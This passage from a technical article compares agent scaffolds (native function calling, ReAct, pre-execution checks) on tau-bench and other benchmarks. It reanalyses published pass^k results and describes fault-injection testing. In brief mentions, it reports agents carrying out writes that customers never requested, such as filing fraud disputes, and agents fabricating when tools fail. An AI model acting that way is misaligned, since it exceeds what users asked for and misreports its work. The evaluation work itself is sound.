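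The formula counts three runs of one task as three different tasks, which makes the range too narrow. It also doesn't account for both designs being tested on the same tasks, which makes the range too wide. If you have the results for each task, you can avoid both errors by comparing the designs task by task.

In a made-up example, agents B and D each run 50 tasks five times. On 30 tasks they succeed equally often. On 12 tasks D succeeds in two more of the five runs than B, a difference of +0.4, and on the other eight it succeeds in one fewer, a difference of −0.2. The average difference is (12 × 0.4 − 8 × 0.2)/50 = 0.064, or 6.4 points in D's favour. The standard deviation of the 50 differences is 0.204, and dividing it by √50 gives a standard error of 0.029. The 95% range is 6.4 ± 5.6 points, or roughly 1 to 12. D is probably better, but the gain could be too small to justify the extra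 model calls.

The margin of error depends mostly on the number of tasks. With the same spread of differences, it would be about ±8 points for the 26 clean airline tasks and ±4 for the 115 retail tasks. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. More runs per task reduce only the random variation within each task, so after a handful of runs, adding new tasks usually helps more. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* includes task-by-task results for 31 systems. Builders can use these to see how much such differences usually vary before paying for a test.

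For pass^k, it is easier to find the range with a program. The program draws 50 tasks at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of each drawn task for both designs. It then calculates the difference in pass^k between the designs. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the range.

None of these ranges accounts for picking the best result afterwards. A builder who tries eight versions of a prompt and reports the best one has had eight chances to get a high score by luck. The builder should therefore test the best version once more against the baseline, on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

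## Comparing the three in customer-service conversations

Two studies have tested several of these designs on τ-bench while holding the model constant. Both got most of their results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now outdated for new agents. The scores below are still the most direct comparison of the three designs on one model, but they support the usual conclusions less strongly than the papers' summaries suggest.

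### Function calling against text agents in 2024

Yao and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on the 115 retail tasks, running each model as three kinds of agent: native function calling without written thoughts, text ReAct, and a text agent that wrote only actions. The agents ran at temperature 0, and GPT-4 played the customer at temperature 1. Each conversation ended after at most 30 agent actions.

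With the strongest models, function calling performed best, followed by ReAct and then acting alone. The function-calling and actions-only agents differed mainly in their action format. Adding thoughts to the actions-only agent, which wrote its actions as text, narrowed the performance gap but did not close it. Yao and colleagues suggest that thoughts helped by connecting what the agent had observed to an action in an unfamiliar format. If so, ReAct was partly compensating for a disadvantage of the text format.

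The second-place finish has held up less well than the first. Sierra's *tau-bench*, the benchmark's code page, lists these scores for GPT-4o on the 50 airline tasks:

| Text agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.365 | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| ReAct | 0.325 | 0.233 | 0.185 | 0.160 |

Acting alone succeeded more often, but ReAct more often succeeded on every run of a task. Neither lead is large enough to mean much. The figures are consistent with four runs per task, which would make the pass^1 gap eight runs out of 200 and the pass^4 gap a single task. The retail half has a larger reversal, in which ReAct and acting alone swapped places between two comparisons while function calling came first in both. Wizwand's *Tool-use performance on Tau-bench Retail (test)*, a page that collects published scores, lists a September 2024 experiment in which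 GPT-4o scored 65.2% with function calling, 63.1% with text actions alone and 54.4% with ReAct. Adding thoughts lowered the text agent's score by almost nine points in that experiment.

The same agent also scored differently from one experiment to the next. GPT-4o with function calling got 35.2% on the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' main results, 33.2% in another of their experiments and 42.4% in the 2025 study below. Yao and colleagues also tested this agent, unchanged, with four ways of prompting the simulated customer. Its airline score was 30.0% when the customer wrote out its reasoning before replying and 40.6% when the customer revised each reply until a checking model accepted it. Some of this variation is chance, since each score comes from 150 runs, but several of the differences between scaffolds are smaller than the gap between these two customer prompts.

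### Five runs of every task

Mishra and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on each of the 165 tasks with each scaffold. Their "Self-Reflection" agent uses the pre-execution check. They did not test retry reflection.

| Tasks | Scaffold | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Function calling | 0.605 | 0.452 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.261 |
| Retail | ReAct | 0.518 | 0.370 | 0.300 | 0.257 | 0.226 |
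| Retail | Pre-execution check | 0.511 | 0.381 | 0.302 | 0.238 | 0.183 |
| Airline | Function calling | 0.424 | 0.312 | 0.266 | 0.232 | 0.200 |
| Airline | ReAct | 0.396 | 0.278 | 0.228 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| Airline | Pre-execution check | 0.448 | 0.314 | 0.256 | 0.224 | 0.200 |

Function calling scores highest in every retail column. Its pass^1 is 8.7 points above ReAct's (rough 95% range 3 to 14) and 9.4 points above the check's (4 to 15). These gaps are probably real for GPT-4o. The pass^5 gaps are less certain. Function calling solved 30 of the 115 tasks in all five runs, ReAct solved 26 and the check solved 21. The widest of these gaps, between function calling and the check, has a range of −3 to +19 points.

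In the airline half, the check has the highest pass^1, with 112 successes in 250 runs against 106 for function calling and 99 for ReAct. Its lead over function calling is 2.4 points, with a range of −6 to +11. At pass^5, the check and function calling each solved ten of the 50 tasks, and ReAct solved nine.

A natural next question is how much of its average success each scaffold keeps when every run has to succeed. Dividing pass^5 by pass^1 gives:

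| Scaffold | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 43% | 47% |
| ReAct | 44% | 45% |
| Pre-execution check | 36% | 45% |

Function calling and ReAct lose about the same proportion of their score when a task must be solved in all five runs. ReAct's lower pass^5 in retail therefore reflects lower accuracy, with no sign that its results vary more between runs. The check seems to lose more in retail, but the difference is only four tasks. It solved 21 in all five runs and would have solved 25 if it had kept 43% of its score, as function calling did.

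The tables contain more information than this ratio uses. With five runs per task, the five pass^k figures determine exactly how many tasks an agent solved five times, four times and so on. For function calling in retail, pass^5 × 115 is 30, so it solved 30 tasks every time. Pass^4 × 115 is 35. A task with four successes in five runs adds one fifth to that total, because only one of the five ways to pick four runs avoids the failure, so the extra 5 must come from 25 such tasks. Working down through the other columns in the same way gives the whole distribution:

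| Retail tasks solved in | 5 runs | 4 runs | 3 runs | 2 runs | 1 run | no run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 30 | 25 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| ReAct | 26 | 18 | 13 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Pre-execution check | 21 | 32 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 28 |

Here the checked agent solved 53 tasks at least four times out of five, nearly as many as function calling's 55, but it failed 28 tasks in every run, more than twice as many as function calling. The verifier may wrongly object to certain correct calls for a reason that comes up each time the task runs. This is a guess, because the published figures don't identify the 28 tasks, and the pattern doesn't appear in the airline half, where the checked agent never solved 13 tasks, function calling 15 and ReAct 17. If a similar pattern appears in your own tests, it is worth reading the conversations for the tasks that only the checked agent always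 fails, because a verifier that misreads one rule is much easier to fix than failures scattered at random.

The distribution also allows a second measure of consistency, the outcome consistency of Rabanser and colleagues, which is (2p−1)² averaged over tasks:

| Scaffold | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| ReAct | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Pre-execution check | 0.58 | 0.57 |

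By outcome consistency, the check is the most consistent of the three in retail and the least consistent in airline. The ratio ranked it least consistent in retail. The 32 retail tasks that it failed exactly once count against it in the ratio, while the 28 that it failed every time raise its outcome consistency. The data don't support a general claim that one of these scaffolds makes GPT-4o more consistent, and such a claim means little unless it specifies how consistency was measured.

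Results also differ between laboratories. For GPT-4o with function calling on retail tasks, Sierra reports a pass^1 of 0.604 and Mishra and colleagues report 0.605, but Sierra's pass^4 is 0.383 and theirs is 0.304. That difference of nine tasks is larger than the gap of about eight tasks between function calling and the check at pass^4 in the 2025 table. A different release of GPT-4o or a different simulated customer could explain the difference between the laboratories.

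### The headline gains of the 2025 study

Mishra and colleagues ran these three agents as baselines for a method of their own, IRMA, which adds the customer's earlier messages, the relevant rules and a shortlist of tools to the agent's input before it acts. According to the abstract, IRMA beats function calling by 12.7 points, ReAct by 16.1 and self-reflection by 19.1 in "overall pass^5 scores", which are averages of the retail and airline scores. People who cite the study will mostly cite these numbers, so I checked them against its tables:

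| IRMA's pass^5 lead over | Abstract | All 165 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| ReAct | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Pre-execution check | 19.1 | 14.6 |

The researchers removed 29 tasks, 19 airline and 10 retail, because they judged the answer key or customer script faulty. The abstract's figures match the study's tables only after this removal, which the abstract doesn't mention.

Removing faulty tasks is reasonable, but here it barely changed how many tasks the agents solved in every run. IRMA's count fell from 58 of the original 165 tasks to 57, and function calling's stayed at 40. IRMA's lead shrank by one task, and the gap in percentage points grew only because there were fewer tasks in total. Mishra and colleagues interpret the wider gap as a sign that IRMA copes better with faulty tasks, but the counts don't support this. They also write that the lead over function calling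 grew from 10 to 16.1 points, but 16.1 is the lead over ReAct.

The comparison with the check also seems to use different numbers of airline tasks. After the removal, the scores of IRMA, ReAct and function calling fit a total of 31 tasks, while the check's scores fit 36. The check solved ten airline tasks in every run, so its score on the same 31 tasks could be at most 10/31, or 32%, rather than the printed 28%. That score would cut IRMA's overall lead from 19.1 points to 16.9.

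The paper also gives two airline pass^1 scores for IRMA, 47.2% in the main results and 45.2% in the appendix. The lower score is almost certainly right, because the text reports that IRMA leads three other models by 20, 22.4 and 9.2 points on the airline tasks, and those leads match only the lower score.

With that score, IRMA was no more accurate than plain function calling. It succeeded in 448 of 825 runs, and function calling in 454. IRMA does seem to improve repeatability, solving 58 tasks every time, compared with 40 for function calling. The rough range for that difference is 1 to 21 percentage points, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. IRMA's design also drew on failed conversations from the same benchmark tasks it was tested on, so part of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

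### How long the conversations were

Mishra and colleagues compared how many turns successful conversations took. They report each baseline's difference from IRMA, and the figures here come from subtracting those differences. Self-reflection took 4.8 more turns than function calling on retail tasks and 7.2 more on airline tasks. ReAct took 2.2 more turns than function calling on airline tasks.

These figures cover only successes, and each scaffold succeeded on somewhat different tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because the researchers describe ReAct agents that called a tool too early, received an error and only then asked the customer for the missing detail. Extra turns also cost money, and later turns cost more because the record resent with each one keeps growing.

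The researchers tried to shorten conversations with a prompt that told the agent to ask its questions before calling tools. With text actions, the prompt made conversations nearly as short as those with function calling. When they combined the prompt with native function calling, performance fell by 12%. The prompt requires every response to contain a "Thought:" and an "Action:" written as JSON, which conflicts with the format a model is trained to use for native calls. This conflict may have caused the drop, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of asking questions first.

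### What current models score, and with which scaffold

Newer models have improved on GPT-4o by far more than any scaffold did. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a 2026 announcement of a spoken version of the benchmark, reports that the best text agents, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, score about 85% on the τ-bench domains. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it replies, scored 54%. The accompanying paper, *τ-Voice*, gives 85% for GPT-5 with reasoning on 278 tasks. These tasks include corrections and the telecom domain, so the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

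Speaking is harder than typing. Voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 took the lead.

The banking domain is much harder than the older ones. Its 97 tasks require, on average, 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026, *τ-Knowledge*). The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent has to find each one and run it through a general tool that takes a tool name and arguments. This weakens one advantage of native function calling, because a strict schema for the general tool can't check the arguments of the tool it runs.

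| Banking result | Best model | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 was both more accurate and more repeatable than GPT-5.2. Its pass^4 was 55% of its pass^1, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2, and it ran 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4. Sierra also found that many models carried out the right actions and then added others that the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. A pre-execution check could verify that the customer had requested each write, but Sierra didn't test one.

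Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has higher and more recent scores. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led its *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a new version of the benchmark in August, so these scores don't continue Sierra's series. In September it replaced the banking test in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of office workflows, so the banking ranking may lack some of the newest models.

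All of these text results come from agents that act through tool calls, and the leading ones reason before acting. Sierra ran its later banking tests at maximum reasoning effort and let each model choose among keyword search, search by meaning and a command line. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which tracks the original airline tasks, now accepts only results from the tool-calling agent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that every model gets the same prompting strategy, without worked examples, and that AutomationBench-AA uses structured tool calls.

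The usual 2026 test agent therefore combines function calling and ReAct, using native calls for actions and the model's own reasoning in place of ReAct's written thoughts. None of these leaderboards also runs text ReAct or a pre-execution check, so their rankings compare models, and a builder can't use them to work out how much a different scaffold would add. The 31-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models doesn't measure the value of reasoning alone either, since the models differ in many other ways.

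## How the model and the task change the ranking

Native function calling ranked first on τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o. The ranking often changes with other models or other kinds of tasks, and it reverses for some open-weight models.

### Six models on two office workflows

*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested six models on two office workflows. In the simpler one, an employee asks for time off, and the agent uses eight tools to check the leave balance, count the days and approve or reject the request. In the harder one, the agent sorts customer requests with 31 tools, handling the easy ones itself and passing the rest to staff. Each workflow has 60 requests, and every agent attempted each request eight times. The agent can't ask questions, so the tests leave out the conversation that makes τ-bench difficult. A run succeeds only if the agent calls every required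 tool with the right arguments, makes no unnecessary writes and reaches the right decision.

The researchers, from the software company ServiceNow, built 18 configurations. An agent worked alone or in a team, where an orchestrator gave tasks to specialist agents. It used text ReAct or function calling, and it either had or lacked two "thinking tools". Some function-calling agents saw summaries instead of the full record, while ReAct agents always saw the full record, so 12 of the configurations used function calling and six used ReAct. Comparing the best ReAct score with the best function-calling score therefore gives function calling twice as many chances at a high score.

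Function calling usually gave the best results. The highest scores were 70.8% on the time-off workflow, from GPT-4.1, and 35.3% on customer requests, from Claude Sonnet 4, both with a single function-calling agent. Apart from GPT-4o, the models invented tools, agents or parameters only when using ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 36% of runs when a team of agents used ReAct, and never in any other configuration.

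The function-calling prompt asks only for a call, while the ReAct prompt asks for a thought first, so these results don't separate the effect of the text format from the effect of reasoning. The ReAct prompt also tells the model to fill in an "observation" field with the result it expects from each tool, and it allows several steps in one reply. The original ReAct code used a stop sequence to prevent the model from writing its own observations. Part of ReAct's deficit may come from this prompt.

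The thinking tools help to separate the two changes. Like Anthropic's think tool, they return whatever text the model passes to them, so they let a function-calling agent reason without leaving the native format. With them, GPT-4.1's success rate on the time-off workflow rose from 48.5% to 70.8%. The next table shows how often a single agent with the full record called the right tools on that workflow. It ignores arguments and final decisions, so the figures differ from the success rates:

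| Model | ReAct | ReAct, thinking tools | Function calling | Function calling, thinking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.0% | 36.5% | 55.2% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.2% | 63.7% | 31.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.4% | 57.9% | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 25.4% | 29.4% | 40.6% |
| o3-mini | 4.2% | 9.2% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with ReAct than with function calling when it had no thinking tools. Adding the tools put function calling slightly ahead, so most of ReAct's lead came from the written reasoning. The model o3-mini reasons internally before it replies in either scaffold, and it gained almost nothing from the thinking tools. Its gap of more than 50 points between the scaffolds probably came from the text format or this particular prompt.

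The task mattered as much as the model. On customer requests, the thinking tools made almost no difference. For o3-mini, the best arrangement depended on the task. On time off, a single function-calling agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs, while a team succeeded in no more than 6%. On customer requests, a team reached 22.3%, while a single function-calling agent reached at most 2%.

Bogavelli and colleagues report that no configuration had a pass^8 above 6.3%, and they conclude that agents are far from reliable. But the 6.3% is the best success rate, 70.8%, raised to the eighth power, rather than a measured pass^8. Other entries in their results match the same calculation (68.1% gives 4.6%, and 67.1% gives 4.1%). A measured pass^8 would be the share of the 60 requests that succeeded in all eight runs, so it would have to be a whole number of sixtieths, such as 5.0% or 6.7%. The calculation assumes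 that every request is equally hard, so the agents' true pass^8 is probably higher than reported.

### Open-weight models on τ-bench

Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, ran τ-bench five times with each of four Qwen models, with their thinking modes off. Several of these researchers had also worked on the GPT-4o comparison. Their self-reflection baseline analyses the agent's intermediate outputs and revises them before it responds. The table gives pass^1, with the number of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs in brackets:

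| Model and tasks | ReAct | Function calling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 17.2% (10) | 24.9% (10) | 31.3% (12) |
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 25.2% (14) | 32.6% (15) | 32.1% (13) |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38.0% (about 15) | 35.0% (13) | 26.7% (9) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, retail | 43.5% (24) | 19.7% (5) | 42.9% (21) |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 32.0% (13) | 27.6% (7) | 33.2% (7) |
| Qwen3-14B, airline | 18.4% (4) | 14.0% (4) | 21.2% (6) |
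| Qwen3-32B, airline | 30.4% (7) | 17.6% (5) | 25.2% (4) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, airline | 24.4% (5) | 15.2% (1) | 28.0% (7) |

The "about 15" is an estimate. The paper gives a pass^5 of 10.0% there, but that would make the drop from pass^4 to pass^5 bigger than the drop from pass^3 to pass^4, which no set of results can produce. The other columns imply 14 to 16 tasks.

ReAct beat function calling in all four airline comparisons and in two of the four retail ones. The largest gap, 24 points for Qwen2.5-72B on retail, is far too large to be chance. Function calling's 7-point lead with Qwen3-14B on retail is probably real too (rough 95% range 2 to 13), but the 3-point gap for Qwen3-32B could easily be chance.

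A 4-billion-parameter model solved more airline tasks in all five runs than any of the larger models, which is a reason to doubt the airline scores. It may have done well because the policy forbids some customers' requests, and the correct outcome in those tasks is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that rarely manages to change the database could pass such tasks every time.

Self-reflection beat ReAct at pass^1 in five of the eight comparisons. When all five runs had to succeed, it stayed ahead in three of those, by two tasks each time, and fell behind in the other two. With Qwen3-4B on retail, its 14-point lead shrank to 12 tasks against 10. With the same model on airline, it went from a 1-point lead to solving six fewer tasks than ReAct. With the two larger models on retail, it was already behind at pass^1. The single-run gains therefore mostly disappear when every run must succeed,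 and a two-task difference is too small to show better consistency.

The order changed again on τ-trait, a version of τ-bench with more varied customer personalities. On its 18 telecom tasks, function calling beat ReAct by more than 20 points with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and by 8 points with Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B, however, did 7 points better with ReAct. On 20 telehealth tasks, the two designs scored within 5 points of each other with every model except Qwen3-4B, which did 11 points better with function calling.

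### What the extra steps cost

FAMA, the researchers' own method, uses GPT-4o to read a model's failed runs and choose helper agents for its most common errors. The helpers add context before the agent acts, such as the customer's recent requests or the relevant rules. FAMA usually scored higher than the baselines. However, its helpers ran on Qwen2.5-72B even when the agent was a 4-billion-parameter model, and they were chosen from failures on the same tasks used for scoring. IRMA gives every model the same helpers. It had improved GPT-4o's repeatability, but it did worse than plain function calling on retail tasks with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

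The researchers measured the tokens that Qwen3-32B generated and the time it took, averaged over τ-bench tasks:

| Agent | Airline tokens | Airline seconds | Retail tokens | Retail seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1,149 | 60 | 1,131 | 49 |
| FAMA | 2,617 | 91 | 2,440 | 57 |
| IRMA | 3,511 | 150 | 3,980 | 112 |
| ReAct, thinking on | 5,730 | 221 | 4,623 | 190 |

FAMA generated more than twice as many tokens as plain ReAct. The paper's overhead figure of about 30% is the helpers' share of all the tokens FAMA generated. These figures leave out input tokens, which made up most of the cost of GPT-4o's agent, and the paper doesn't report costs for function calling or self-reflection.

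The main comparison excludes thinking models on the grounds that long reasoning fills the context window. The reported overflow counts support this only for agents with helpers. ReAct with thinking on never overflowed, while FAMA with a thinking Qwen3-32B overflowed in 20 of 575 retail runs. Thinking also made the ReAct agent almost four times slower, which is a better reason to exclude it here.

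### Why the order reverses

If models do best in the call format they learned in training, native calls should win wherever a model has trouble writing actions as text. The best evidence comes from Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They gave three models tasks from eight scientific fields, such as identifying a compound from its spectra or running a molecular simulation. Each model worked once with text ReAct and once with native calls. Counting the 17 combinations of field and difficulty equally gives these average scores:

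| Model | Text ReAct | Native calls | Runs with malformed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.32 | 41% |

gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, rarely succeeded with the text format, usually because it wrote invalid JSON or left out closing tags. The researchers didn't use constrained sampling or retries to correct these errors. The paper nevertheless attributes only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold, against 41.4% to the model's reasoning ability. Its statistical analysis assumes that the scaffold has the same effect on all three language models, so it can't represent an advantage that only one of them has.

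Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with ReAct, which training on the format doesn't explain. ReAct's lead came from tasks where the agent has to form and test hypotheses, on which Claude averaged 0.48 with ReAct and 0.37 with native calls. The two methods were level on the other tasks. Experts who read a sample of the runs marked 240 explicit plans by Claude under ReAct and 34 under native calling. This fits the AgentArch results for Claude Sonnet 4. Written reasoning helps and an unfamiliar text format hurts, and which effect is larger depends on the model and the task.

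A mismatch between the call format a model expects and the one its software uses could explain the worst function-calling scores. With function calling, Qwen2.5-72B solved only five retail tasks in all five runs, though smaller Qwen models did much better. Saeidi and colleagues don't describe the chat template or parser they used. But the same model scored 41% on telehealth and 44% on telecom with function calling, only 2 and 7 points below ReAct. A parser that couldn't read its calls at all would have failed there too. If a format mismatch caused the low retail score, it must have affected only some calls, and it would be visible in the raw outputs.

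A mismatch is more likely for Llama 3.3 70B. In AgentArch's function-calling configurations, it repeated a call with identical arguments in at least 89% of customer-request runs. The AgentArch prompt pastes the history into a user message as text, whereas a native loop returns each result in its own message with the ID of the call. A model used to native records may not identify the pasted text as a record of its earlier calls. The other five models mostly coped with the pasted history, so the problem would have to be specific to Llama. Other studies have also found that Llama models handle native calls badly.

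Model size fits almost none of the results beyond the Qwen retail scores, where the two small models did better with function calling and the two large ones with ReAct. All four did better with ReAct on airline tasks. In AgentArch, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better with single-agent ReAct and the larger GPT-4.1 with function calling. Qwen2.5-72B is also from an older generation than the other three, so differences between its scores and theirs could come from size or training.

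Size may still affect how much help a model needs. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that how well a model learns to carry out a scaffold's strategy unaided depends on the model's size, how long it can reason and how complicated the strategy is. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested plain ReAct on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters in simulated physical environments, but no model succeeded in more than a tenth of attempts, which is too few successes to compare sizes.

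Nobody has properly tested how the length of the policy affects the ranking. Saeidi and colleagues found that all four Qwen models often broke the shop's rules or misread the conversation, and argue that the models forget the rules as the conversation grows. That would favour scaffolds that repeat the rules, but the researchers didn't run the same tasks with a shorter policy. AgentArch's customer-request workflow has long, messy documents, and the thinking tools helped less there than on the simpler workflow, so long instructions don't automatically make written reasoning more valuable.

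How the agent gets the policy seems to matter for some models. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-flash-next complied in 93.6% of cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 82.1% when it had to find the policy by searching. The choice of scaffold made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash.

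### Current models

Most comparisons on current models are between whole harnesses, which differ in their tools and prompts as well as their action format. The spread in results between harnesses still gives a rough idea of how much the code around the model matters.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared ReAct with two planning scaffolds on GAIA's research questions, after registering the hypotheses in advance. In one scaffold, a planner divides the task, an actor carries it out, and a rater reviews progress, which is a form of self-reflection. In the other, the model writes a complete plan and then executes it. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) ran models on long office tasks in several languages, using four harnesses that included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared a minimal command-line coding agent with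 full coding products. With the model fixed, the gaps between the best and worst harness were:

| Study | Model | Task | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7 | harder GAIA questions | 14 or 28 |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 | harder GAIA questions | 6 |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 | office tasks | 22.5 |
| *PolyWorkBench* | GLM-5.1 | office tasks | 0.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Max | repairing software | 2.7 |
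| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3.7-Max | writing programs from scratch | 9.5 |

On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model gained at least as much from planning as the weaker ones, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. The 28-point figure leaves out runs broken by an API fault, almost all of them in the planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. If the fault affected hard questions more often, leaving those runs out makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are. The ReAct agent also had a different web tool and no text editor, which may explain some of its deficit.

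ReAct made the most tool calls in this test. Averaged over the five models, it made 22 per attempt at a harder question, compared with 8.8 for the planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the plan written in advance. But planning first did not work well for every model. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to plan first, its lowest score with any of the three scaffolds.

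Coding provides the best evidence that the gap has narrowed. Among Qwen models, the full product's lead over the minimal agent in repairing software fell from 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max. On 300 tasks, that is a drop from 18 tasks to eight, which could be chance. When the models had to write whole programs, only the strongest gained consistently from the more complex harness. Hu and colleagues also added four file tools with native calling to the minimal agent, which raised scores by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This slightly favours native calls, but the new tools may have helped regardless of the format.

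*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of software tasks depending on the harness, while Claude Opus stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. The comparison favors Claude Opus, the newer model, because its lowest score comes from Opus 4 and the other two from Opus 4.5. A badly matched harness can still halve a strong model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% on a software test when moved from a coding agent to a general-purpose one.

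A simple loop can be enough if the tools suit the model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a single ReAct-based agent that matched or beat the model makers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 coding and terminal tests. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), text-based thinking tools had little effect on coding agents, whereas thinking tools produced large gains for GPT-4.1 in AgentArch. Letting the coding agents act by writing code gave similar results with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% lower token cost.

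None of these studies changes only the action format, from text to native calls, in a current reasoning model with its reasoning left on. Starace and Hu et al. both switched reasoning off. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tested web agents in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, but used different models in each, so the harness and the model changed together. Some recent "ReAct" agents, such as those in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), emit native function calls. The closest to such a test is still AgentArch's test of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, but the prompt asked the model to make up its own observations.

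## Testing with faults, rewording and changed tools

τ-bench keeps its tools and customer scripts fixed. To find out how an agent copes with failing tools or reworded requests, a tester has to cause them on purpose, as Rabanser and colleagues did for their robustness scores. When the change is a failing tool, software engineers call this fault injection.

### Causing the changes

Most tests put a small wrapper around the agent's tools. For each call, the wrapper draws a random number and either passes the call on, answers with an error, or runs the call and alters the result. With a fixed random seed, a tester can repeat the same schedule of faults. Changes to the customer's side go into the script. Here are eight changes a tester could make to Mei Davis's conversation:

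| Change | How the test causes it | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout before the write | The wrapper reports a timeout and never runs the return | Looks up the order, sees "delivered" and tries again |
| Timeout after the write | The return goes through, but the wrapper replaces the confirmation with a timeout | Looks up the order, sees "return requested" and tells her |
| Rate limit | The wrapper refuses all calls for five seconds | Waits, then repeats the call |
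| Partial data | The order lookup leaves out the chair | Notices that she mentioned a chair |
| Stale data | The product lookup returns last week's prices | Compares them with another source, if it has one |
| Renamed field | The return tool now expects `items` instead of `item_ids` | Reads the error and uses the new name |
| Rewording | She asks to "send back" the bottle and "swap" the rest | Reaches the same outcome |
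| Correction | After hearing the two sums, she prefers the exchanges | Processes the exchanges instead |

Both timeouts produce the same message, so this pair of tests shows whether the agent checks the order before repeating a write. τ-bench's shop would refuse a second return anyway, so the tester has to look for the check in the log.

The tester still checks the final database to judge whether a run succeeded. Rewording a request shouldn't change the correct outcome, so the tester can reuse the answer key. If the user actually changes their mind, the tester needs a new key.

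The tester also has to choose how long each fault lasts, because retrying works when a fault is brief, while a permanent fault requires the agent to switch tools or admit failure. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, estimated the mix of real faults from 13,824 failure reports about public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. About 91% of the reported failures were permanent. Of all the reported failures, 71% came with an explicit error and another 19% returned wrong or unusable data. People rarely report a timeout that clears by itself, so brief faults are probably more common than in these reports.

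The amount of disturbance also affects the results. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on simulated smartphone tasks with varying amounts of random tool errors and distracting events. It completed 31.2% of the tasks with no disturbance, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the standard level and 8.1% at the highest. A test at a single level could therefore show no harm or a large drop, depending on the level chosen.

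The wrapper should log every fault that takes effect. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planned one fault in each of 2,100 runs. In 118 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, a partial-data fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

To check whether a fix works, a builder needs to reproduce the failure. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the real tool responses from one run. It runs the agent again with one response altered and replays the rest from the recording until the agent's calls diverge from those in the original run. The builder can then switch on the fix and repeat the run with the same fault.

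### ReliabilityBench: ReAct with and without reflection

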